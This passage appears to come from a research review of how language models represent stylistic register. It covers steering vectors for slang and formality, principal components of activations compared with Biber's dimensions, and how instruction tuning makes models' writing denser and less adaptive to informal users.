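Across the six new languages, average formality fell from 0.63 at the formal end to 0.23 at the informal end. Steering at layer 9 had a similar but weaker effect.

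Any large push might damage the text, and the judge might rate damaged text as informal. The researchers checked this with five sets of random SAE features. In the latest version, the core gave correlations of −0.79 in English and −0.74 in German at three widely spaced strengths, while the random sets averaged close to zero in both. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, stayed fairly stable over the main range of strengths. About 90% of completions stayed in the intended language, and nearly all the others switched to English.

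Some steered completions contained slang that exists only in the language the model was writing, which is the best evidence that the vector does more than insert translations of "dude". The model's shared representation still seems to rely on English, because the words the vector promotes most directly are English. SAE features found through Hebrew or Russian slang also promote English words such as "gonna" and "awesome".

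In a stricter test, the researchers steered each of the three original languages with SAE features that ranked in the top 20 for the other two but not for the language itself. At layer 20 the correlations were −0.72 for English and −0.77 for both Hebrew and Russian, slightly stronger than those for the core. This supports the claim that informality is shared across languages, but it also means that the core isn't unique, because other sets of SAE features have the same effect. Informality seems to be spread over many overlapping directions, and averaging almost any good selection of them is enough to steer it.

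### Was the change gradual?

The results are what we would expect if the model had an axis of formality, but a model that switched between two modes of writing could also produce them. Correlation is a poor test of gradual change. If every completion were fully formal at the three lowest strengths and fully informal at the three highest, the correlation would be −0.88, stronger than any in the table.

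The average scores are more useful, since they fell fairly steadily in most languages. But a changing mix of formal and informal completions could also produce that pattern. If formal completions score 0.8 and informal ones 0.1, then a shift from 75% formal to 19% formal would produce the observed averages of 0.63 and 0.23 without any completion in a middle register. As with continuations of an ambiguous text, checking the individual scores at intermediate strengths would show whether they form one cluster, as an axis predicts, or two. Five of the 20 English openings are already informal ("Yo, that party was"), so this check should use only the neutral ones.

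The way the researchers built the vector can't settle the question either. They contrasted two labels, slang and literal, and any such contrast yields a direction whether or not the model represents informality on a scale. It would be better to start with sentences that people had rated for informality, from stiff through neutral to heavily colloquial, and compare the strength of each SAE feature with the ratings. If feature 35440 became steadily stronger as sentences became more casual, that would be evidence, independent of steering, of a graded representation.

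The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another weak point. Its scores correlated with human ratings at $r = 0.62$, based on 30 completions in each of four languages and one human rater per language. Random errors of this size would make the steering correlations look weaker than they are. A systematic bias would be worse, and the judge's instructions give some reason to suspect one. They define 0 as "very informal, casual, slang, colloquial", so a completion with one slang word in otherwise neutral prose may well score low. The scores may therefore reflect slang, which the vector was built to produce, more than informality in general.

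The researchers acknowledge that slang, which is short-lived vocabulary that marks membership of a group, differs from informal register, which is a broad and stable way of communicating that also affects syntax. They argue that the steering results connect the two, since a vector built from single words changed the formality of whole completions. That argument depends on the judge's ability to distinguish slang from informal register. The results also come from a single model of nine billion parameters, and a different model might share less between languages.

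### Formality and the first dimension

How much this has to do with Biber's first dimension depends on what "formality" means. Some linguists define it through word classes. *Variation in the contextuality of language* proposes a formality score that rises with nouns, adjectives, articles and prepositions, and falls with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n + \mathit{adj} + \mathit{prep} + \mathit{art} - \mathit{pron} - v - \mathit{adv} - \mathit{int} + 100\right)$$

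Each term is a percentage of all the words in the text. The idea is that formal language states its meaning explicitly, while informal language relies on context that speaker and listener share. Factor analyses in seven languages each found a similar factor to be the most important. Formality in this sense is close to the first dimension with its sign reversed.

Slang is another matter. Compare these two sentences:

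- I think you'd love it, that gig was good.
- I think you'd love it, that gig was sick.

Most people would call the second less formal. But both have the same pronouns, contraction and private verbs, and "good" and "sick" are adjectives of the same length, so the two have identical scores on the first dimension and identical $F$ scores. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) lists the main linguistic features on the first dimension, and slang vocabulary isn't among them. Adding slang such as "dudes" and "vibes" could even move a text slightly the wrong way, because these words are nouns, which count towards the informational end.

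The two properties also don't always match in whole registers. In Biber and Egbert's chart of the 1988 results, professional letters score about −4 on the first dimension and published humour about −8. A business letter is usually more formal than a humorous essay, but its writer is addressing somebody and so uses "you", "I" and questions. A humorous essay may be full of jokes and still be dense, edited prose. Even within research articles, which are all formal, Biber and Egbert report an oral/literate dimension, with theoretical philosophy towards one end and quantitative physics towards the other.

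Formality and the first dimension vary together in conversation. When Biber analysed conversations alone, casual ones had more contractions and more first- and second-person pronouns, while workplace ones had longer words and more nominalisations, such as "decision" from "decide". The two are therefore probably well correlated across ordinary texts, and a direction for one will partly predict the other. The slang study is unusual because its contrast probably left the first dimension almost unchanged.

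An experiment could use the same steering vector to generate longer English texts, then count their contractions, second-person pronouns and private verbs with a program such as BiberPlus. If these rose with the steering strength, the model would be linking slang to the grammatical features of involvement, even though the contrast did not require that link. If only the slang increased, the shared direction would be largely unrelated to Biber's dimension.

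### From text to images

A different formality vector did change a linguistic feature on the first dimension. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied models that use the same weights to generate text and images, producing each image as a sequence of tokens. To compute a formality steering vector for one of these models, UniAR, they took 100 pairs of sentences like "I need to go" and "I gotta go" and averaged the difference in activations between the two versions.

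Applying the vector changed the opening of an email from "Hey" to "Dear". In messages to a friend, contractions fell from 49 to 0 across twenty prompts. The effect depended on the task, as a theory of register would predict. For example, a description of a bowl of fruit hardly changed. At high strengths, the vector also changed the content, and it added the claim that "the noise was not my fault" to an apology for a noisy party.

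Zeng and colleagues then added the same vector to image tokens. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a person at a desk or a basket of laundry, without mentioning clothes or formality. Steering towards formal language produced suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry. Steering towards colloquial language made the scenes warmer and more cluttered.

The direction also affects images, which have no contractions, so it must encode more than the grammar of the sentences it came from. UniAR may have linked formal language with the situations in which people use it, which would fit Biber and Conrad's view that register begins with the situation. But Zeng and colleagues judged these images by eye, without scoring them, and for formality they tested only the transfer from text to images. UniAR's image tokens also come from an encoder already aligned with language, which may make transfer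 easier than in other models.

Their measurements for other concepts suggest that text and images might share a direction for formality. In UniAR's middle layers, images and sentences lay far apart even when they expressed the same thing. The average happy image was over ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. Yet the direction from sad to happy was fairly similar in images and text, with a cosine of 0.47. If formality works the same way, formal images and formal sentences lie in different parts of the model's representation space, but the direction from informal to formal is similar for both. This would count against a simple discrete view in which formal sentences and formal images belong to the same cluster. It would still allow separate formal and informal clusters within each medium, arranged in parallel.

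### Figurative language as a comparison

Slang might transfer between languages because of something particular to informality, or because steering vectors for style usually transfer. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors for figurative language transfer. They built vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm from human-labelled examples in six languages, then used each vector to steer four models as they continued plain image captions in another language. Across 408 combinations, the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

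Liu and colleagues also separated what the languages share from what is particular to each. For a target language with vector $v$, they averaged the corresponding vectors from the other languages to get a unit vector $m$, and then removed that component from $v$:

$$r = v - (v \cdot m)\, m$$

They scaled $r$ to unit length and steered with it at the same strength. In English, Qwen3-8B used the intended figures of speech in 10.2% of outputs without steering, 21.9% with the English vector, 29.8% with the average of the other languages' vectors, and 8.6% with the remainder $r$. Across all models and languages, the average from other languages matched or beat the language's own vector in 15 of 24 cases, and the remainder did worse than the full vector in all 24. But the remainder often retained some effect, so the shared part does not account for all of the vector's effect.

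Some of what transfers may be register. The literal examples were captions, which are short factual descriptions, while the figurative examples came from other kinds of text. A vector built from that contrast will probably point away from captions as well as towards metaphor, and Liu and colleagues warn that their directions may reflect genre and register. Replacing the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets still gave gains on average. But vectors averaged from the other figures of speech also worked, which suggests some of the shared direction is a general move away from plain description.

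The comparison makes the slang result less surprising, since informality is evidently not the only style with a shared direction. It may also explain the weak results in Georgian and Amharic. With Qwen3-8B, vectors built from Bengali worked well in other languages, with an average gain of 18.9 points, but vectors from other languages had no benefit in Bengali. When prompted directly for figurative Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced it only 20.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for Ministral. A language can therefore share the direction even if the model writes that language too poorly for the vectors to have an effect. Gemma may have the same difficulty with Georgian slang, which could be checked by prompting it for some.

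## Stylistic axes found without labels

The slang vector came from a contrast the researchers chose in advance, and such a contrast yields a direction even if activations rarely vary much along it. A researcher can instead leave out the labels and look for the directions along which activations vary most. Biber's factor analysis worked in much the same way on texts, without genre labels.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often lose to simple baselines at detecting or steering a concept that has already been specified, but are good at finding concepts that nobody has specified. Finding a model's main axes of register is the second kind of task.

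### Principal components and factors

The simplest unsupervised method is principal component analysis (PCA). It takes a set of activations $h$, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction of unit length along which they vary most:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \mathrm{Var}(v^{\top} h)$$

Each component after the first is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all those before it. Argamon notes that researchers have used both PCA and factor analysis for multi-dimensional analysis of texts. The two often give similar results, but they differ in ways that affect any comparison between a model and Biber's dimensions. The table draws partly on *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language models' test scores.

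| | PCA of activations | Factor analysis as Biber used it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for | all the variance | only the variance that linguistic features share |
| Axes | at right angles, in order of variance | rotated to be easy to interpret, and may correlate |
| What the data determine | each axis, apart from its sign | only the space that the axes span |
| Scale | usually raw values, so large ones count for more | standardised rates, so all count equally |

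A researcher can rotate principal components too. The rotated axes span the same space, but the first no longer captures as much variance as possible. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, used rotation to choose stylistic scales for a test of personalised chatbots. They analysed ratings of finished texts rather than activations. A language model rated 10,000 chatbot responses on 112 qualities, 24 of which were dropped because their ratings hardly varied. Comparison with random data suggested that the rest contained at most 12 real components. The researchers kept ten and rotated them so that each depended mainly on a few qualities. "Casual" and "persuasive" fell on different components, much as Biber's analysis separates involvement from persuasion.

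The sign of a component is arbitrary because $v$ and $-v$ capture the same variance. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) shows this in a Czech–English translation model. The first component of the model's word embeddings ran from verbs to nouns, and its direction flipped in one of three training runs. The verb–noun contrast is also central to Biber's first dimension, but these embeddings represent single words, so the component may reflect only parts of speech.

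Scale causes a more serious problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, because a handful of entries take very large values at a few token positions, largely regardless of the text. Excluding the first token cut the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%.

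Averaging over a text doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the first token of every text carries the same large extra vector $m$. The average over $n$ tokens then contains $m/n$, which is ten times as large for a 100-token text as for a 1,000-token text. The first principal component could therefore measure length. A study of register would need to use texts of equal length and remove or rescale the extreme entries before running PCA.

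Nor does an axis found without labels have to be a continuous scale. If a share $p$ of texts forms one tight cluster around $\mu_A$ and the rest form another around $\mu_B$, the variance along the line between them is about

$$p(1-p)\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

If texts form two clusters that are far apart, the line between the clusters becomes the first principal component. PCA can show that a contrast is major, but a researcher has to look at how texts are distributed along the axis to see whether the contrast is graded.

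### Thirty completions of one prompt

In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) applied PCA to the variation in a model's own writing. Their 20 prompts asked for things such as a description of a thunderstorm, witty banter between two characters, or an urgent Slack message about a production crash. The model completed each prompt 30 times, with enough randomness for the completions to differ. Mallavarapu and Gu averaged the activations from the second-to-last layer over each completion, which gave 30 vectors per prompt, and kept the first two principal components.

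To find out what a component stood for, they steered with $+0.6$ or $-0.6$ times the component as the model wrote new completions. Another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave a one-word label for the main stylistic difference between the two texts. It then picked the text with more of that quality, which fixed the sign of the axis. For a message celebrating a project launch, one axis in Qwen3.5-4B was labeled "Formality". The text at one end began "Hey Team!" and the other began "Greetings esteemed colleagues".

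For each prompt, eight people had separately listed up to five "magic sliders" they would like for controlling the style of the output. A label counted as correct if its sentence embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with the embedding of one of their requests. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of labels were correct, averaged over nine repetitions of the whole procedure. The axes covered 43.6% of what each person had asked for, and the maximum possible with only two axes per prompt was 51.7%. The same people rated how well the steered texts fitted the labels, and 75.6% of ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

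These results suggest that some major axes of variation in the activations correspond to styles that people recognise. The percentages are harder to interpret, partly because they depend on the matching threshold. In one of the nine repetitions, precision changed as follows:

| Cosine needed for a match | Labels that matched a request |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 80.0% |
| 0.65 | 62.5% |
| 0.75 | 47.5% |
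| 0.85 | 35.0% |
| exact match | 25.0% |

Some leniency in matching is reasonable, since even "Sarcasm" and "Snarkiness" have a cosine similarity of only about 0.68. But the eight people made an average of 3.9 requests each per prompt, so each label had about 31 chances to match. A labelling model that answered "Formality" every time might do quite well. It would help to match each label against the requests for a different prompt, and to steer along random directions and label the results in the same way.

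Mallavarapu and Gu tested a text-only baseline by running PCA on sentence embeddings of the same completions, and only 38.4% of the resulting labels matched a request. This is some evidence that the model's activations organise style better than an outside encoder does, but the encoder they chose is designed to represent meaning. An encoder trained on style, or simple counts of linguistic features, would be harder to beat. A sentence encoder also can't steer the model, so the labeller presumably compared ordinary completions in the baseline and exaggerated ones in the main experiment.

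Across the nine repetitions, 82.5% of labels reappeared for the same prompt. This measures how stable the labels are, but two runs could both label an axis "Formality" even if the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The cosine between the vectors would show whether they point the same way, both across runs and across prompts as different as a Slack message and a thunderstorm. If the "Formality" axes pointed the same way across all 20 prompts, the model would probably have a general axis of formality. Without that comparison, each axis is known to apply only to the prompt that produced it.

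DeepSeek-7B-Chat did much worse than Qwen, with a precision of 35.3%. Its leading components mostly tracked structure and formatting. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that training for strict formatting may have pushed stylistic variation into lower components, which they did not examine. They also did not control for response length or bullet points in any model. Still, the result shows that the main axis of variation need not be stylistic, even when every completion answers the same prompt.

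Nobody has compared these axes with corpus dimensions. Doing so would take little work: a researcher could score the completions with BiberPlus and correlate the scores with the completions' positions on each component. The completions would have to be longer, because a short paragraph gives an unreliable dimension score. The prompts also fix the situation, so the variation between completions is closer to style, in Biber and Conrad's sense, than to register. Still, Gracheva found that texts within a register differ in much the same ways as registers do, which is a reason to expect some overlap between the axes and the dimensions.

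### Spaces trained to represent style

Other researchers start from encoders trained to represent style, usually by placing texts by the same author close together. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on style embeddings of 3,353 human-written stories. The first component accounted for 88.5% of the variance, and they interpreted it as literary register. Stories from *The New Yorker* averaged 0.22 on this component, while workshop stories averaged −2.07 and stories from a self-publishing website −1.99.

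If Li and colleagues standardised these scores over all the stories, as the averages suggest, the three sources explain about 46% of the variance along the axis. More than half of the variance would then be among stories from the same source, so the component would capture more than where a story appeared. It is less certain that the component represents literary register, because *The New Yorker* supplied 90% of the stories, from 1945 to 2019, and the axis could partly reflect period or the magazine's editing.

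Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, translated style embeddings into words. They compiled 1,010 stylistic instructions, such as "Use short, punchy words", and had three language models answer questions while following one to ten of them. This produced 1.8 million texts with known instructions. They then trained a small network to convert a text's style embedding into 20 vectors that a frozen language model could process like tokens. The frozen model had to write out the original instructions from these vectors.

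The recovered instructions were closer to the originals than descriptions written by a language model that had read the text. Those descriptions did worse than instructions drawn at random from the dataset. When a model followed the recovered instructions to answer a new question, its answer was also closer in style to the original text than answers from competing methods. The embeddings therefore contain a good deal of specific information about style.

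A t-SNE plot of the embeddings shows a separate cluster for most of the instructions it includes, though some clusters overlap, such as those for professional language and for compound sentences. This separation is weak evidence for discrete styles, because each text came from a discrete instruction and t-SNE preserves neighbours but can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Kim and Jurgens cite earlier work in which controlled changes of style shifted such embeddings in consistent directions, which fits a dimensional view better.

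Their decoder could help test whether the space is continuous. A researcher could move in small steps from the embedding of a casual text to that of a formal one and decode each step. If the space is continuous, the decoded descriptions should include intermediate ones, such as "mostly plain with some contractions". But the decoder learned only from fixed instructions, so it might jump between them even in a continuous space. The encoder is a language model retrained to recognise authors, so its space may differ from that of an ordinary chat model. The texts are all answers to questions, which leaves out most registers.

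### What a match with Biber's factors would look like

No published study appears to have run PCA or factor analysis on a model's activations over a corpus of mixed registers and compared the result with Biber's factors. The closest is Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, who fitted factor analysis to 100 million activations from The Pile, a large and varied training corpus. Their method divides the activations into thousands of regions and gives each region its own centre and ten factors:

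$$h \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, $W_k$ holds its factors, and $z$ gives the activation's position on them. In Llama-3.1-8B, one region contained uses of the word "National" and another covered film genres, with factors that separated fantasy from detective stories. Shafran and colleagues did not look for register, and because each activation belonged to a single token, vocabulary and topic were likely to dominate. Their model is still useful here because it allows for both categories and continuous variation. Researchers could fit it to activations averaged over whole texts and check whether a few regions or a few factors described new texts better.

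Related work shows that axes found without labels can be few and can resemble those found in people. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), 4 to 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance in a model's personas. Cutler and Condon ran PCA on a model's embeddings of personality adjectives and recovered three of the five factors found in human ratings, as described in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025).

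For register, nobody can measure the angle between a principal component and a corpus dimension, because one is a direction among activations and the other a direction among linguistic features. But both give every text a score. If $s_i$ is the list of texts' scores on component $i$ and $D_k$ is the list of their scores on Biber's dimension $k$, the first $m$ components together explain

$$R_k^2(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{corr}(s_i, D_k)^2$$

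of the variance in that dimension. The squares simply add up because component scores are uncorrelated over the texts used to compute them. Suppose that Dimension 1 has correlations of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.4 with the first three components. No single component matches it well, yet together they explain 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 77% of its variance. Rotating the three components would leave that total unchanged, and squaring removes the arbitrary signs.

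With enough components, the sum will approach 1 for any property, so $m$ has to be small and the researcher should confirm the result on new texts. The possible outcomes would mean different things:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The first few components predict most of Biber's dimensions, within genres too | The model's main axes span much the same space as his |
| They predict only Dimensions 1 and 2 | The match is limited to the contrasts that recur across languages |
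| They predict differences between genres but none within them | The main axes separate genres |
| Only many later components together predict the scores | Register is readable but is not a main axis |

Vocabulary alone could produce the first result. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (Degli Esposti and Montemurro, 2026) applied PCA to fixed word embeddings, one text at a time, and found interpretable contrasts in meaning along the leading components. It also proves that shuffling a text's words leaves every component unchanged, so these contrasts depend only on which words the text contains and how often. A search for stylistic axes therefore needs the same baseline of averaged token embeddings as a probing study. It also needs to control for topic, because a corpus of sermons and football commentaries would probably have religion and sport among its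 main axes.

Czech would be a good second test. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses an existing analysis of Czech that derived eight dimensions from 137 linguistic features. If a multilingual model's axes reflect how register works in each language, its activations on Czech texts should correspond to those eight dimensions.

The researcher could test whether the model represents register as dimensions or as genres by subtracting each genre's average activation from its texts and running PCA again on what remains. If the model uses continuous dimensions, the new axes should resemble those that separate the genres, because a dimension such as involvement would vary among sermons in much the same way as it varies between sermons and conversations. If the model stored only genre labels, there would be no particular reason to expect the same axes within genres.

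## Where models' own writing falls on the dimensions

Researchers can score a model's writing on Biber's dimensions as they would any other text, without looking inside the model. This evidence is indirect, but there is far more of it than evidence from probes, and it shows which registers models use.

Compared with human writing, a model's registers may all shift in the same direction along a dimension, or they may move closer together. The table shows both effects with invented scores for Biber's first dimension, where a higher score means more involved writing.

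| Register | Human writers | Shift of −10 | Half the spread | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 35 | 25 | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| Fiction | 5 | −5 | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| Academic prose | −16 | −26 | −4 | −14 |
| Average | 8 | −2 | 8 | −2 |

If $\bar{D}_g$ is the human average for register $g$ and $\bar{D}$ is the average over all registers, the model's average for that register is

$$M_g = \bar{D} + s + c\,(\bar{D}_g - \bar{D})$$

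where $s$ is the shift and $c$ is the share of the spread that remains. In the last column, $s = -10$ and $c = 0.5$. Academic prose then differs from the human figure by only 2 points, and conversation by 23.5. A researcher who studied academic prose alone would find almost no difference, and one who studied conversation alone couldn't tell a shift from a loss of spread. Texts within a register may also become more alike, which doesn't affect these averages.

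### A shift towards dense prose

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models roughly the first 500 words of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the next 500 words of the original. Their main corpus has 8,290 texts, each continued by GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3.

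GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on the ropes, he waited") 5.3 times as often as people did, nominalisations 2.1 times as often, and phrasal coordination ("pollution and waste") 1.9 times as often. It used agentless passives about half as often as people did.

Reinhart and colleagues describe this style as noun-heavy and informationally dense. None of these four features counts towards Biber's first dimension in his 1988 analysis, although the description resembles the low end of that dimension. Nominalisations and phrasal coordination belong to Dimension 3 (elaborated reference), agentless passives to Dimension 5 (abstract style), and present participial clauses to the narrative dimension. We should therefore expect models to score higher than people on elaborated reference and lower on abstract style.

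Milička, Marklová and Cvrček found this pattern in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They ran a similar continuation experiment with 16 models on a varied corpus of contemporary British English and computed all six dimension scores. Most models shifted towards informational production on Dimension 1, towards elaborated reference, and away from abstract style. The shift towards elaborated reference was the most consistent, while scores on the narrative dimension barely changed.

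The small change on the narrative dimension could be the net result of two larger, opposite changes. Participial clauses and past-tense verbs both raise a text's narrative score, so a model that uses too many participial clauses and too few past-tense verbs could still have a normal score. Comparing the individual linguistic features would show whether this happens.

The benchmark's main measure also needs careful reading. It divides the average shift by the standard error of the difference between two halves of the same human texts:

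$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\mathrm{SE}(I_d)}$$

Dividing by the standard error takes account of how much human texts change as they go on, but the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10, a shift of one point gives $b_d = 1$ with 100 texts and $b_d = 10$ with 10,000. A large value therefore means that a shift is well established, though the shift may still be small. Milička and colleagues conclude that models imitate Czech much less well than English, because the best overall score in Czech was about as bad as the worst in English. That comparison is only fair if the two corpora contain similar numbers of texts.

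In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues tested seven open instruction-tuned models in five registers. Their prompts described the situation, such as who was talking and about what, rather than including a 500-word sample, which gives the model a lot to copy. They compared 600 texts per model and register with human texts, using a distance that is zero only if all 67 linguistic features have the same distribution in both sets. Every model was further from the human texts than two human samples were from each other. In conversation, all seven models were less involved than people.

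On the other dimensions, whether models scored higher or lower than humans depended on the register. Academic introductions by six of the seven models were more narrative than human ones, while some models wrote fiction that was less narrative than human fiction. This pattern would appear if models' writing varied less between registers than human writing does, because registers that normally score low would score higher and those that normally score high would score lower.

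### Do the registers move closer together?

The most direct report of a loss of variation concerns an old model, GPT-3.5. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with texts the model wrote on the same topics in November 2023. It uses Biber's method but derives its own dimensions from a new factor analysis of 20 linguistic features.

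Their first dimension resembles Biber's, with nouns at one end and private verbs and present-tense verbs at the other. The human essays and encyclopedia entries scored far apart on it, but ChatGPT's essays and entries both scored close to human-written Wikipedia entries. On their third dimension, which is mostly past tense, ChatGPT's texts were less narrative than the human texts and varied less.

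The wording of the prompt may explain part of the levelling. Dentella and colleagues tried two prompts for each register and also compared the texts by their function words, such as "not" and "that". When they asked the model to "pretend to be a college student", its essays were indistinguishable from its encyclopedia entries on the main axis of that comparison. When they just asked for a college essay, the essays and entries differed clearly, though less than the human texts did. They ran the factor analysis only on texts from the "pretend" prompt, so it might have shown less levelling with the other prompt.

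Other results are mixed. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's chat version with a version that continues text, and found that press and academic writing stayed in much the same place. Fiction, normally at the opposite end of Dimension 1, became "even more skewed", which suggests that the gap between registers widened. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 failed differently, with some of its texts clustering around −30 on Dimension 1, well below the average of about −18 for official documents in Biber's corpus.

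Nieth and colleagues added up the variances of all 67 linguistic features within each register. The models generally varied less than people in academic writing, news, fiction and how-to articles, but they varied more than people in conversation, which a single fixed style can't explain.

Rewriting experiments allow each text to be compared with its own original. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) scored texts on four of Biber's dimensions before and after automatic rewriting to protect privacy. The rewritten texts were less involved and less narrative. But this rewriting is meant to hide personal traits, so ordinary editing may have a smaller effect.

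In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to revise 86 student essays from 2021. The models' revisions all moved the essays in a similar direction in a space of sentence embeddings, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. Sentence embeddings mainly represent meaning, so these movements are weak evidence about register.

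### What instruction tuning changes

Meta released Llama 3 as base models, which only continue text, and as instruction-tuned models. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base models used most linguistic features at close to human rates, while the tuned models differed much more. A linear classifier could tell the base models' writing from human writing only about 75% of the time, but it was far more accurate for the tuned models. The base and tuned models share their pretraining text, so that text alone can't explain the difference.

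Milička and colleagues found that base models came closest to human writing. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model did best overall in English, with an average shift comparable to the difference between two halves of a human text. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did unusually well on elaborated reference, where most other models failed. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because only the tuned models needed an instruction to continue the text.

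*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion because it found no statistically significant rise in stylistic divergence across four pairs of base and tuned models. But measured divergence rose in three of the four pairs, and even an almost thirteenfold rise in one of them wasn't statistically significant. The result is therefore poor evidence that tuning has no effect.

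To find out which stage of tuning matters, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten series of open models whose developers had released every stage. They wrote 287 requests in standard English, informal English, formal English and several dialects, and measured how far the replies adapted to the user:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{difference between replies to the two versions}}{\text{difference between the two versions of the request}}$$

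A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the replies don't differ at all. Words copied from the request don't count. The table gives the ratio, as a percentage, for informal requests to five of the tested models.

| Model | Base model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 42.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 38.5 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.3 | 0.7 |
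| OLMo-2-7B | 2.3 | 0.9 |

The base models' starting figures depend heavily on the format of the request. OLMo-2-7B starts at 2.3% here but at 41.3% when the request is in chat format, so the size of the fall from base to tuned model is uncertain. A better-controlled comparison keeps the chat format fixed and measures only the effect of preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies. Preference training reduced adaptation to informal requests in all ten series.

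After preference training, OLMo-2-7B's replies still adapted to formal requests at 14.1%. If the model's range had narrowed at both ends, this figure would have fallen too, so the model seems to have lost mainly the informal end.

Tuning doesn't remove the ability to write in other styles. By default, OLMo-2-7B used features of African American English at 0.9% of the rate in authentic texts. When Kou and colleagues asked it to reply in the user's variety, the figure rose to 56.7%. They tested a dialect and don't report the same test for informal register, but the result shows that a model's default style may reveal little about what it can write.

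Further training can also bring models' writing closer to a register. *llm style*, Reinhart's annotated reading list, describes a 2025 study in which Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko fine-tuned models on a collection of tweets. The fine-tuning greatly reduced the differences between human and model tweets in Biber's linguistic features.

### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that were already old by 2026. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) added text from three 2025 models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, to the academic part of Reinhart's corpus. Together with GPT-4o, these models used longer words and more present participles, nominalisations and attributive adjectives than either students or professional statisticians.

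A linear classifier separated writing by students, professionals and models with 99.5% accuracy. That figure overstates the difference in style, because the students and professionals wrote about statistics while the models continued articles from many fields. Colando and colleagues also pooled the four models, so GPT-4o could account for some of the pattern.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected 1,428 replies from 120 conversations in which another model played a casual human user. According to *llm style*, most of the models they tested stacked more nouns together than people do in conversation. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with a penalty on length, and it came to prefer some of the denser constructions, so pressure to be brief might be one cause of the shift.

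Recent models thus still tend to write dense, noun-heavy prose and still fail to match the register of informal users. Kou and colleagues found this failure to match in Qwen3.5 and five deployed chatbots, none of which adapted to informal requests by more than 5.3%. It is much less certain that recent models flatten the differences between registers or avoid narration, because Dentella and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5, and later studies of other models gave mixed results.

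### A detector built from SAE features

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to recognise AI-generated text and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the model's activations. They had a language model describe each SAE feature, kept the features whose descriptions predicted their activity well, and trained a simple classifier on those.

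On academic peer reviews, the classifier was almost perfect. Many of the SAE features that marked AI text had little to do with register, such as one for the word "thorough" and another for double colons after bold headings. Two of those that marked human text are closer to Biber's linguistic features:

| SAE feature | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | 78,205 | 10,209 |
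| "seem" or "seems" expressing an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |

Colando and colleagues found that first-person pronouns and "seem" were more typical of peer reviews written by students than of those written by models. First-person pronouns count towards involvement, and "seem" belongs to Biber's weak seventh factor, academic hedging. Since all the texts are peer reviews, these sparse autoencoder (SAE) features mark a difference within one register.

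None of the top SAE features represents involvement as a whole, but the method would probably have missed one that did. Dugan and colleagues recorded only each SAE feature's highest activation in a document, not how often it was active, and register is largely a matter of frequency. Their filter also favours SAE features that are easy to describe, such as those for single words.

### From output back to activations

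A narrow range of output can have very different causes inside the model. Suppose $u$ is the level of involvement that a situation calls for, as the model represents it in its activations, and the text it writes has a dimension score of

$$D = a + b\,u$$

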